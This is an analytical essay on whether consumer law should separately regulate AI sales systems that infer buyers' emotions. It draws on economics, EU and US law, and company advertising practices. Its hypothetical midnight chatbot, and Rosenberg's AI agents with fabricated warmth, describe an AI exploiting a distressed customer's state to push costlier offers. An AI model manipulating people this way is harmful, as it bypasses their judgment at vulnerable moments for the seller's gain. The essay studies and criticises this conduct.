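# Emotion-Reading AI and Consumer Protection: Should the Seller's Advantage Be Regulated on Its Own?

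## Emotion inference and unequal information in consumer markets

Emotion inference is any automated estimate of a person's emotional state, or affect, such as mood, arousal or distress. The estimate can draw on a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a typed sentence. Shop assistants and car dealers have always judged how their customers feel, and customers have done the same to them. When an AI system does the selling, it can estimate how the buyer feels, but the buyer can read nothing comparable in the system. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, calls this emotional asymmetry. Lawyers and regulators must now decide whether consumer law should treat it as a separate problem.

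Suppose a woman is shopping for bed linen on a home-goods website near midnight, using a chatbot that answers questions and can also make offers. She explains that her partner of six years moved out that evening and that she can't sleep. The chatbot can just answer her question about linen, or it can also offer her something more expensive, such as a new mattress, either then or the next afternoon. It can quote the list price, a discount that expires at midnight, or a higher price than it would show someone who seemed to be comparing shops. No employee reads the conversation. The chatbot decides whether to make an offer, when, and at what price based on the goal the retailer trained or instructed it to pursue. If that goal is revenue, her state of mind becomes another input to those decisions.

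### What the software takes in and what it puts out

Faces and voices are the best-known inputs for emotion inference, but *Nothing to Be Happy about* (2021), a law article on consumer emotions, also lists words, images, gaze, gesture, gait, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance, pupil width and the force with which someone presses a device. In the midnight example, the retailer needs no camera or microphone, only text and behaviour, such as what the woman wrote, the hour and the pages she keeps going back to. Inferring her emotions from these falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", which covers only inference from biometric data.

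The output varies just as much. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two long-standing formats in their survey of the technical field, *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*. One is a label, often from the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The other is a set of scores, usually for valence (how pleasant the state is), arousal (how activated the person is) and sometimes dominance (how much in control the person feels). A system might label the woman at midnight "sad", or score her low on valence and dominance and rather high on arousal, given that she can't sleep.

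Older systems could return only the output format they were trained to produce. A large language model takes the signals together with a written instruction, which determines whether it returns a label, a score or a paragraph of explanation. Writing the instruction takes very little work. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that defines emotional arousal in a few lines and then tells a general-purpose model to rate a recorded parliamentary speech on a scale from very subdued to very aroused. A retailer that already runs a chatbot on such a model would not have to buy a separate emotion product.

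Some systems change their replies without showing users the emotion estimates behind the change. Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, built a chatbot that alters its answer while the user is still reading it. Their software converts webcam images into probabilities for seven facial expressions, then into four states (engaged, confused, frustrated and bored). It keeps a running estimate so that a single blink or frown does not trigger a change. When signs of frustration persist, it switches style at the next sentence break and offers a sympathetic acknowledgement; for confusion, it might offer an example or simpler words. Twenty people tried it on information-seeking tasks. They reported larger learning gains than with an ordinary chatbot built on the same model, and their sessions were 21% shorter than with the non-adaptive systems. The chatbot was built to explain things, and the study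 did not examine sales. But its designers chose to reward engagement, and another designer could reward purchases.

Aura computes an explicit state that an inspector could look for, but a language model may never record one. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that small classifiers, known as probes, trained on the internal states of language models recovered a richer emotional signal than the models gave when asked to name the emotion. So a shopping assistant could respond to a customer's sadness by softening its tone or offering a discount sooner, without the word "sad" appearing in any record the retailer keeps. The finding doesn't show that a model uses the signal when it picks an offer. But the absence of a label is weak evidence that the model did not infer an emotion, which is a problem for any rule that depends on labels.

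How well these outputs match what a person feels is a separate question, and bodily signals can reveal almost nothing about it. In a small virtual-reality experiment reported in *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, Argasiński (2026) found that a system could stage emotional events for its users but could infer little from their physiological responses.

### Knowing more about the product, knowing more about the buyer

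Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. The standard example is the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is good, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car for sale then gets worse, buyers will pay less, and more owners decide not to sell.

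Akerlof's arithmetic shows that unequal information can stop trade entirely. In his example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only the owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of *p*. At any price, buyers would pay more than the average car is worth to them, so nobody buys.

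His remedies were guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which give a disappointed buyer a way to retaliate; and licensing. Lawmakers have relied on disclosure. In *AI and Consumer Protection*, Terryn and Martos Marquez describe information as the main corrective in EU consumer law, with deeper intervention, such as rules on what a contract may contain, as a fallback. This reasoning is sound for used cars, because the buyer lacks a fact about the car, and once she has it and can trust it, she is in roughly the same position as the seller.

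Buyers used to have the advantage in information about themselves. Akerlof's second example is medical insurance for people over 65, where applicants know far more about their health than the insurer does. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026), in *Inverse selection*, argue that big data can reverse this advantage. In their model, the customer knows her own habits, which the insurer can't verify, and neither side observes a physical vulnerability she may have. Only the insurer knows, from its records of other people, how strongly such habits and vulnerabilities are correlated, so it can judge better than she can what habits like hers imply.

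The woman shopping on the home-goods site at midnight is in a similar position. She knows she is unhappy and said so herself, but she doesn't know what the retailer may have learned from thousands of earlier conversations about how people who write such messages at such hours respond to a mattress, a countdown or a slightly higher price. The retailer's advantage in knowledge can also grow as she types. Rosenberg compares the arrangement to a thermostat because the system tries some influence, detects the reaction, adjusts and tries again. He adds that a platform can store which tactics worked on a given person, while that person learns nothing lasting about the system.

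### Why disclosure may not close the gap

Suppose the retailer adds a line above the chat window stating that the assistant estimates customers' moods. The seller still has its estimate of the woman's mood, and she gains no similar insight into the seller because, as Rosenberg points out, the warmth in a chatbot's wording reflects no feeling that she could read. To protect herself, she would have to guess which offers would have looked different on a better day and discount them by the right amount. She would have to do this that same night, while still in the state that puts her judgment in doubt.

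Experience with privacy notices has not been encouraging. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) treats transparency duties as an attempt to reduce an information asymmetry, which it says persists because people rarely know what a firm does with their data and find it hard to foresee what later use will bring. Firms usually do know. *Data Collection by an Informed Seller* cites a 2019 survey in which 59% of US adults said they understood little about what companies did with the data they collected. Better notices might reduce that share, but they would do less about the behavioural market failures discussed in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025), which come from people's tendency to err and so can persist even when people have the facts.

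Disclosure does help a buyer who can act on what it contains. The *Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection* (2026), by Brunnermeier and colleagues, models a regulator forcing the insurer to publish its statistical knowledge. The customer is never worse off and is sometimes strictly better off, though the insurer loses profit and total surplus falls because the market provides less insurance. But the customer in this model learns the actual pattern and reasons from it without mistakes. The shopping assistant's equivalent would be a message telling the shopper what share of customers in her situation accept the mattress offer and what share later regret it. A mood notice gives her very little to act on. Akerlof's guarantee probably carries over better, because a free right to return the mattress lets her decide again after she has slept.

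### Persuasion, manipulation and the legal yardsticks

Some uses a seller makes of an emotional estimate are unobjectionable. *Nothing to Be Happy about* mentions hotlines that pass angry callers to a human being and cars that respond to a driver's tiredness, but it also warns of systems that encourage "retail therapy" when a customer seems sad. The usual test is whether the seller is persuading or manipulating. Persuasion gives a person reasons, for instance that the mattress suits people with back pain. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses, as when the assistant invents a deadline because distressed customers tend not to check. The hardest case to classify is a true and relevant statement about the mattress that the system times for the moment when she is least able to weigh it.

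Economists have tried to judge a seller's information advantage by its effect on buyers. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that offers a user a series of products while she slowly learns which are good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults don't show at first, and the platform can identify them from the behaviour of similar users. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform's extra knowledge benefits the user, because the platform mostly steers her towards better products. If the gloss lasts, the platform does better by promoting glossy bad products, and she ends up worse off than if the platform had no extra knowledge. A wider choice of products increases this harm.

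The model does not include emotional state, though Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* quotes Ali Makhdoumi, one of the model's four creators, as saying that platforms can predict and exploit impulse buying. Distress might make almost any product seem better for a while. But the model's user can learn from repeated purchases, and someone who buys a single expensive mattress while distressed doesn't get that chance.

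This measure defines manipulation as influence that leaves the user worse off. The definition above depends on the kind of influence, not its result, so a manipulated customer may still be delighted with her mattress. The most relevant legal systems differ in much the same way. Terryn and Martos Marquez describe EU consumer law as protecting self-determination, the ability to choose according to one's own preferences. American unfairness law starts from injury to consumers.

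European authorities usually assess a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Critics object that real people are less careful, and that the standard lets traders exploit their predictable mistakes. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how traders treat consumers, gives vulnerable groups more protection. An authority can judge a practice by its effect on the average member of such a group if the trader could reasonably foresee that effect. The directive names infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability.

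Heartbreak is not on the list of vulnerabilities, and the woman may be an average consumer again within days. But the European Commission's guidance treats the list as open and vulnerability as dependent on the situation, so she could still qualify. A retailer whose own software has just scored a customer as distressed would also struggle to argue that it could not foresee the effect. Terryn and Martos Marquez doubt that broadening the category will be enough. They side with scholars who hold that most people, if not all, are potentially vulnerable in digital markets because of how those markets are built.

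In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses a three-part test to decide whether a practice is unfair. The injury to consumers must be substantial, must not be one they could reasonably have avoided, and must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test comes from a 1980 policy statement. According to a later FTC account, the agency used its unfairness power during part of the 1970s against any practice it thought offended public policy, which alarmed Congress. In 1994, Congress added the statement's principles to the statute.

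In the midnight case, the injury might be the price of a mattress the customer did not want, or a mark-up on one she did. The retailer would reply that she could have closed the window, and a regulator could answer that customers can't avoid a mark-up they can't see. The retailer would then point to the customers the same system had served well. What the seller knew about her feelings is not an element of the test. If she suffers no substantial injury, the practice is not unfair under the test, however much more the seller knew than she did.

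Should consumer law treat it as a separate wrong for a seller to use a system that estimates a buyer's emotional state when the buyer can read nothing comparable in return, or do existing rules on manipulation, personal data and unfair practices already cover the harmful cases? The answer depends partly on two factual questions, how accurate the estimates are and whether they make selling or persuading more effective. It also depends on how far current law reaches and whether anyone could draft a separate rule that authorities could enforce.

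## The argument for a separate rule

The case for regulating a seller's psychological advantage predates sales chatbots. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that firms would become able to identify when a particular customer judges badly and sell to her at those moments. He was extending a 1999 idea from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who coined the term "market manipulation" for the way companies profit from people's predictable mistakes. For example, a price of $9.99 works because shoppers read it as nearer to $9 than to $10. Hanson and Kysar expected competition to spread such tricks, since a firm that refused to use them could lose business to firms that did. Regulators mostly ignored the theory. Calo suggests that the stakes were too low to hold their attention, because customers only paid slightly too much or bought something on impulse.

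Calo thought data would make the seller's advantage matter more. People increasingly buy through a website or device someone else designed, so the firm can record what each customer does, control what she sees, and approach her instead of waiting for her to come in. Calo described how a firm might search its records for customers' weaknesses. It would model how customers usually behave, pick out the purchases that departed from the pattern in the firm's favour, and note what the circumstances had in common, such as the hour, the place or even the colour of the page. When those circumstances recurred, it would make an offer. In his invented example, a jeweller who found that people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut could profit without knowing why they did.

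A firm could also pitch the same product differently to each person. Calo cites work by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues on "persuasion profiling", in which a firm uses software to learn which kind of appeal moves a given person. Someone who tends to follow the crowd sees a toothpaste described as a best seller, while someone who worries about missing out sees the same toothpaste offered "while supplies last".

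A firm could also watch for a consumer's emotional state. Calo opens with a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". The study described women on average, but Calo asks what an advertiser might do if it could determine how one person felt at one moment. Later he imagines a man who updates his social media profile after a parent's death, then sees advertisements with a father-and-son theme and can't tell whether the two are connected.

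Calo argues that anyone, not only a member of a protected group, can be vulnerable for a short time under the right conditions. A firm with enough data can wait for those conditions or create them, and he thinks the case for intervention is stronger when the firm creates them. If he is right, European law's distinction between average and vulnerable consumers would mean little in the markets where firms have the most data.

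Calo did not want to outlaw personalisation, which can include showing larger type to someone with poor eyesight. His test is whether the firm's interests and the customer's diverge. His example is a florist that raises its price for a woman because it knows she has just had a fight with her spouse. The test is looser than it looks, because the interests of buyers and sellers always diverge on price. The woman is also not obviously making a mistake if she buys, since she may well want flowers more than she did the day before. Calo's fuller account of manipulation requires a gap between what a customer would do in her own interest and what she does when pushed. The woman shopping for bed linen at midnight fits that account better, if she buys a mattress that she would have refused after a night's sleep.

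### A seller that talks back

The firm Calo describes studies its records and then adjusts a page, a price or an advertisement. Rosenberg, a technologist at Unanimous AI, imagines an AI sales agent that monitors the customer's reaction to each thing it says. His complaint about emotional asymmetry covers the emotions the agent displays as well as those it reads, because the feeling in its voice or face is fabricated and may have been chosen for its effect on her. People judge a salesperson partly by tone and expression. With an AI agent, that habit could mislead the customer, because a designer can give the agent the hesitation or warmth most likely to win her trust.

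Rosenberg expects avatars to vary their voice, accent, clothes and mannerisms from one customer to the next. They might even blend a trace of the customer's own features into their faces, which he reports can increase trust. He illustrates this with *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film in which a family eats at a restaurant while wearing AI glasses. The husband, wife and son each see a different waiter, and each waiter reads its customer's expressions to sell more.

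Rosenberg lists six other asymmetries besides the emotional one. The agent may know the customer's history, remember which tactics worked on her, know more facts, be better trained in negotiation, reason better than she does, and receive the deference people give to experts. A rule about emotion would not address the other six, and Rosenberg doesn't try to show how much of the danger comes from emotion alone. He argues from engineering analogies and imagined scenes, and reports no experiment of his own on selling. He writes that using AI agents to upsell customers "is not a societal threat" and worries more about the same methods being used for propaganda. He still wants limits on how companies track and use emotional data, and protection from predatory conversational advertising.

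In *Targeting on the Basis of Emotions as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Cartwright, Hyde and Leesakul, three lawyers at the University of Nottingham, propose two ways the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might apply. Targeting consumers on the basis of their emotions could count as an aggressive practice, which impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. It could also breach professional diligence, the standard of care and good faith that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader.

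They distinguish between instigating, exacerbating and exploiting an emotion. In the midnight example, a cheerful advertisement for bed linen would instigate a feeling, a chatbot that kept mentioning the empty half of the bed would exacerbate one, and a chatbot that merely noticed her distress and brought forward the mattress offer would exploit one. None of these requires a false statement. But both of the lawyers' routes rely on a directive already in force, so their work better supports the claim that emotion targeting is unfair than the claim that Europe needs a new rule against it.

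### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. The system infers emotional states that the buyer did not mean to disclose, or did not mean to disclose for use in a sale.
2. A person's emotional state changes which offers she will accept.
3. The system adapts its offers and its wording to that state during the conversation.
4. The buyer cannot notice the adaptation, and cannot read the system in return.
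5. The bargain is therefore unfair, even when everything the system tells her is true.

The second half of the first premise is meant to cover cases like the midnight one. The woman typed out her news herself, so nobody uncovered a secret. Her defenders would answer that she was explaining why she needed sheets, not giving the retailer a reason to steer her towards the expensive mattresses.

The first four premises are empirical, and any of them could be false of a particular product. Researchers dispute how accurately software reads emotion and whether the readings help anyone to sell. Whether a system adapts during the conversation depends on how its owner built it. The Aura chatbot shows that such adaptation is feasible, but its designers used it to explain things rather than to sell. As for the fourth premise, the buyer can't read feelings in a system that fabricates its displays of feeling,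 but she may notice that it is adapting to her. Some customers will get suspicious when a discount appears just after they mention a bad day.

The conclusion is moral, so the four facts can't establish it without a moral premise. That premise might be that it is wrong to profit from someone's weakness when she has not offered it for that purpose, cannot see it being used and cannot do the same in return. Calo openly assumes his own version, that a consumer's autonomy consists in being able to act in her own interest and that it should matter legally when she can't. A reader could accept all four facts and still hold that a bargain is fair as long as nobody lies or threatens and the mattress is worth its price.

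The words "even when everything the system tells her is true" matter because laws against deception already cover lies, such as invented deadlines. The advocates want a separate rule because they also object to a system timing a true statement for a customer's weakest moment.

### The comparison with a good salesperson

A skilled car dealer fits much of this description. He notices that a customer is anxious, knows that anxious people like to be told a car is safe, and changes his pitch as he talks. He may also be pretending to like her. If that is enough to make a bargain unfair, then selling has always been unfair, and few legislators would want to say so.

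Calo concedes that an aggressive salesperson may detect and exploit a vulnerability. But he argues that in the past, salespeople could give personal attention to only so many customers, while mass advertising reached millions but treated them much alike. Digital firms can personalize their selling and still reach millions, which he calls the "systemization of the personal". He adds that a salesperson can't rebuild the shop around each customer's way of thinking or change her own appearance on the spot to seem more trustworthy, and that she often knows only what the customer reveals through appearance and speech.

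Scale makes a practice more harmful in total, but it doesn't obviously make any single sale worse. If a dealer can legally take advantage of a grieving widow, anyone who wants to ban software from doing the same has to explain why. One possible practical reason is that legislators can tolerate an occasional wrong that is hard to prove, but act once a company can repeat it a million times a day. That seems reasonable, but it applies equally to software that exploits forgetfulness, poor arithmetic or a fear of missing out, so it supports a general rule on automated manipulation rather than a separate one for emotion.

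The better argument for singling out emotion is reciprocity. A customer facing the dealer can read him too. She can see that he is in a hurry, or that he looked away when she asked about the gearbox, and if his friendliness is false, she can sometimes tell. He may also feel sorry for her and let her go home, whereas a chatbot would hold back only if its owner had built it to. Rosenberg's point about fabricated feeling belongs here because it identifies something the customer loses when software replaces the dealer, regardless of how many other customers there are.

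The argument from reciprocity also has a problem, because an asymmetry between buyer and seller is probably not wrong in itself. A person buying by telephone can't see the seller's face, and a customer who is bad at reading people is at a disadvantage in every shop, but neither has obviously been wronged. A chatbot that detected the woman's distress and therefore held back the mattress offer would also have an advantage over her, but would be using it for her benefit. It is more defensible to claim that using the asymmetry against the buyer's interests is wrong, and that she is less able to protect herself from such use by a chatbot than by a human seller.

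The law has sometimes regulated a bargaining situation even when no one has lied. Calo points to the cooling-off period that the FTC introduced for door-to-door sales in 1972. A person who answers the door has had no time to get into a critical frame of mind, as she would on her way to a shop, and she may find it hard to end the conversation without being rude. He also cites estate agents who act for buyers. Such an agent knows what the buyer can afford but earns more commission if she pays more, so some jurisdictions impose a duty of fair dealing on him. These are the advocates' best legal precedents, but neither rule mentions emotion, and it is easier to close a chat window than to turn away a salesperson at the door.

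### What companies have done with emotional signals

Advertisers have wanted this kind of information for years. In 2016 Facebook let users react to posts with emotions such as anger as well as a "like". Fortune (2016) reported that the company would at first count every reaction as a like when it chose advertisements. It also quoted Jonathan Adams of the advertising agency Maxus Americas as saying, "I think we should be able to use it for targeting."

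The best-known evidence came a year later, when the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a confidential document from Facebook's Australian office. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), the document was 23 pages long, and Facebook confirmed that it was real. It reportedly described how the company could monitor posts, pictures and online activity to work out when people as young as 14 felt stressed, insecure or "worthless", and when they needed "a confidence boost". SFist (2017) relayed reports that two Facebook executives had written it as part of a pitch to a major Australian bank. University at Buffalo's *Facebook has ability to let advertisers know when teens feel 'worthless.'* (2017) quotes law professor Mark Bartholomew, who said that this was "crossing a line between trying to persuade people and manipulating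 them".

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the story's premise misleading and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. According to the company, a researcher had done the analysis with anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and nobody had ever used it to target advertisements. Facebook admitted that the work had bypassed its process for reviewing research.

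The dispute has continued. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later testified about the targeting of teenagers by emotional state in a hearing reported by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The hearing included a screenshot of an internal chat in which a policy director asked whether Facebook was researching young mothers and their emotional state, and a colleague answered "yes". Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and referred to its 2017 statement.

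On this evidence, Facebook's staff studied users' moods and thought an advertiser would care about the results. It doesn't establish that an advertiser ever bought access to unhappy teenagers. Facebook's defence that the data were aggregated is only partly reassuring, because an advertiser who learns when a group tends to feel low can time a campaign accordingly, as the Monday-morning study recommended, without identifying anyone.

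Companies now have a richer source of information about emotions, because people tell chatbots how they feel. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges in its advertising policy that people may turn to the chatbot "during difficult or vulnerable moments". Much of this talk may have nothing to do with buying, but people state outright the feelings that Facebook's researcher had to infer from posts and pictures.

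Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's voice and text conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements and posts they see. It said more than a billion people used Meta AI each month. Naidu (2025) confirmed from Instagram's revised privacy policy that the change went ahead. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but MacRumors (2025) noted that they can only keep AI conversations from being used this way by not talking to the AI. The change did not initially apply in the EU or the UK.

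Meta gives a harmless example, in which someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. It also promises not to use conversations about certain topics for advertising, including health, religion, sexual orientation and politics. Emotional state is not on the list. A conversation about depression would presumably count as health, but one about a partner moving out might not fall under any excluded topic. Meta has not said that it picks advertisements by mood, but its stated exclusions would not clearly prevent it from doing so.

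OpenAI has promised more. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which covered 89 countries, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that the advertising business was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

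ChatGPT's advertisements are selected in stages. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching advertisements. A language model also interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model considers what the user seems to want across several turns. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company chooses advertisements for "expected relevance and outcomes" and can draw on past chats and memory if personalisation is on. If distressed people clicked more often on some kinds of offer, a system built to predict outcomes might learn to favour those offers.

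Turning personalisation off would not have helped the woman at midnight much. In *ChatGPT-Werbung*, Cornelißen (2026) examined OpenAI's privacy policy for EU users and found that even the company's generic advertisements may draw on the current chat, the user's location, device type and the time of day. Most of the information the home-goods retailer had was what she typed and when she typed it.

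OpenAI does set limits directly relevant to her case. It keeps advertisements away from accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, and from conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Its advertising policy also rules out advertisements in certain conversations involving "personal hardship, emotional vulnerability, or other sensitive situations". To keep that promise, OpenAI's software has to recognise emotional vulnerability, so a company may need to infer emotion to avoid exploiting it.

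Adapting a sales pitch to the user's reactions, sentence by sentence, is central to the advocates' argument, but ChatGPT's advertisements, as OpenAI describes them, don't do this either. OpenAI says they appear in labelled boxes below the answer and that advertisers can't influence what the chatbot writes. The closest they come is a feature that lets users message an advertiser through an advertisement. An advertiser that answered those messages with its own chatbot would be in much the same position as the retailer selling mattresses.

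These protections are company policy, and the policy has changed. When the tests began, OpenAI ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By August, it had changed its rules four times since March and was accepting some advertisements for health and financial services, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). It still keeps advertisements out of personal health conversations. But a user who confides in ChatGPT is relying on an exclusion that OpenAI can change, and OpenAI earns money from the conversations it doesn't exclude.

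## The arguments against a separate rule

OpenAI promises not to exploit people's vulnerability, but it needs to detect that vulnerability to keep the promise. Industry groups in Brussels have turned this into a general objection that a law protecting people at vulnerable moments may push companies to look for those moments. They also make the simpler argument that European law already protects such people and that governments should enforce it before adding to it.

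### Existing law and the vulnerability paradox

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, set out both points in May 2026. The European Commission was then preparing the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), an overhaul of EU consumer law that it proposed on 11 November. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) starts from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives children specific protection and, with narrow exceptions, prohibits firms from processing special-category data, such as data about health or sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice has extended that prohibition to data from which a firm could infer such a characteristic with enough likelihood. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also bans using special-category data to target advertising. CIPL argues that new rules based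 on vulnerability would overlap with these laws and leave companies less sure what the law requires.

CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) adds the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to the list. The article, published in October, reports on a roundtable that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, held with officials, consumer organisations, academics and industry experts. It attributes no view to a named speaker, so it is better evidence of what the industry thinks than of what the guests agreed on.

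On this view, data protection law can protect the woman shopping for bed linen at midnight, as can the laws against deception. If her remark about not sleeping counts as health data, the retailer must meet one of the GDPR's exceptions before using it to sell her a mattress.

The paradox arises when legislators try to protect anyone who is vulnerable at the time, as well as fixed groups such as children. CIPL notes that an advertisement may be a problem only for someone fighting an addiction, and that people's health and finances change. To avoid exploiting distressed customers, a retailer would have to find out which customers were distressed and keep checking. CIPL expects companies to respond by collecting or inferring more about everyone, including behavioural patterns and psychological traits. They might also avoid privacy-enhancing technologies, because a firm that can't see sensitive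 details can't check whether it has misused them. Such a rule would then lead firms to profile customers more, though it was meant to protect them from the effects of profiling. That would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a firm should process no more personal data than it needs.

CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) applied the same reasoning to the Commission's proposal when it came out. The proposal counts some personal misfortunes as a source of vulnerability, which CCIA warned could force digital services to monitor their users' behavior.

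The paradox is a serious problem for a duty to shield vulnerable people, but much less of one for a ban on using emotional estimates to sell, because a retailer that makes no such estimates can comply without detecting anyone's emotions. Such a ban would probably reduce profiling. The difficult case is a chatbot that responds to sadness without recording it, as a language model might. Its owner may not know whether sad customers get different offers. The owner could find out without using data about real people, by sending the chatbot messages from invented customers who are identical except that some mention a break-up, and comparing the offers.

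The Commission seems to have anticipated the objection. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed articles on personalised advertising and pricing state that traders need not process extra personal data to work out who is a minor or vulnerable. The blog adds that this makes the prohibitions narrower than they look, since they apply only when the trader knows of the consumer's status "with reasonable certainty". A trader could therefore comply by not checking the consumer's status. Even with the Commission's drafting, a duty that depends on the customer's condition tends to either encourage surveillance or excuse ignorance.

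If legislators regulate sellers' conduct towards everyone, no one has to identify which customers are vulnerable. A ban on fake countdowns, for example, protects a distressed shopper whether or not anyone knows she is distressed. CIPL itself recommends this approach. It asks the Commission to define unfair practices more precisely, and its examples include personalisation that deceives people or intentionally bypasses what they want. A rule against timing offers to a customer's distress could be written in the same way, so CIPL's argument is stronger against a broad category of vulnerable people than against a narrow rule on emotional targeting.

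### Whether existing law is enough

The protections on CIPL's list also have gaps. The DSA's advertising ban applies to online platforms, and a shop that sells its own goods through its own chatbot generally isn't one. The GDPR's prohibition might cover the woman's sleeplessness but not the breakup that caused it, which is not obviously a health matter. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) points out that aiming a sales message at vulnerable adults is not unfair in itself under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Their vulnerability only changes the point of view from which a judge assesses the message. The paper calls the concept's role in practice "extremely limited".

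Companies may carry on doing something even where the law prohibits it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations, concedes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing consumer law often bans deceptive design. But she complains that the bans have not stopped such designs from spreading, because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. That figure covers unfair practices of every kind, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm, if any, comes from reading emotions.

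CCIA also says that authorities have not enforced current rules consistently, but concludes that they should do so before anyone writes more rules. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the wording of the law is part of the reason enforcement has failed, and she welcomes outright bans because they set clear boundaries. Her argument is convincing for tricks that anyone can find on a screen, such as a hidden cancel button, but less convincing for emotional targeting. An inspector can't tell from a mattress offer whether the customer's mood prompted it, however clearly the law forbids such targeting.

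### What a ban could cost

Emotion inference has good uses besides passing angry callers to a person, and a badly drafted rule could prohibit all of them along with the bad ones. A chatbot that detects confusion about a contract can explain the terms again before the customer signs. If a customer writes that she wants to die, the chatbot should abandon the sale and tell her where to get help, which it can do only if it recognises what she means. Even the home-goods retailer could use its estimate to remind the woman that she can return the mattress.

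Some of these benefits don't require software to infer anything. The retailer could give every customer a button for reaching a person and a generous right of return. But someone in a crisis may not press the button, so software that detects the crisis can still help.

Supporters of a separate rule can reply that each of these examples uses the estimate to help the customer, and that they object only to using it against her. That answers the objection if firms keep the two uses separate. But a company that builds a system to detect distress for safety reasons also has a distress score that its sales team may want. Software may also serve both purposes at once. For example, a chatbot might calm a frustrated customer and so keep her from abandoning her basket, and both she and the retailer may be pleased with the result.

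### A problem wider than emotion

Some scholars who favour much stronger consumer law would also have reason to doubt a rule about emotion, because they see the problem in the whole digital environment. Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues (2021) developed the idea of digital asymmetry in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, which BEUC published. The report shifts attention from what consumers know to companies' power over them, according to a summary on a legal blog (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, *New study on consumer protection in the digital age*, 2021). A platform designs the setting where people choose, so it decides which options they see and how much effort each one takes. The report also found that privacy controls are often ineffective and can give people a false sense of security.

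In their 2022 article, Helberger and colleagues describe digital vulnerability as a "universal state of defencelessness" in the face of power imbalances, whereas European law treats the vulnerable consumer as an exception. They call this vulnerability architectural, because sellers build their influence into the design of a service; relational, because a seller's knowledge of a customer grows as their dealings continue; and data-driven, because profiling lets a seller discover individual biases and needs that no one would notice by looking at the customer. They add that chatbots and virtual assistants can trigger vulnerabilities in their users, or even create new ones.

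The theory draws on the legal philosopher Martha Fineman, who holds that everyone is vulnerable because everyone has a body that can be harmed. On this view, singling out certain groups stigmatises them and wrongly implies that everyone else is not vulnerable. International bodies have moved some way in the same direction. OECD (2023) research found that vulnerability in the digital age increasingly affects "most, if not all, consumers", and BEUC wants the EU to redefine the average consumer accordingly.

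The theory of Helberger and her colleagues implies an objection to a separate emotion rule, though they do not argue against such a rule by name. In the midnight example, suppose the retailer deletes everything that refers to the woman's mood. It still has records of the hour, the pages she keeps going back to, how long she hesitates and what similar customers went on to buy. A system that learns from those records might make the same offer at the same moment without representing her feelings. Or it might exploit a different weakness, such as her difficulty in comparing prices on a small screen. A rule about emotion would allow both.

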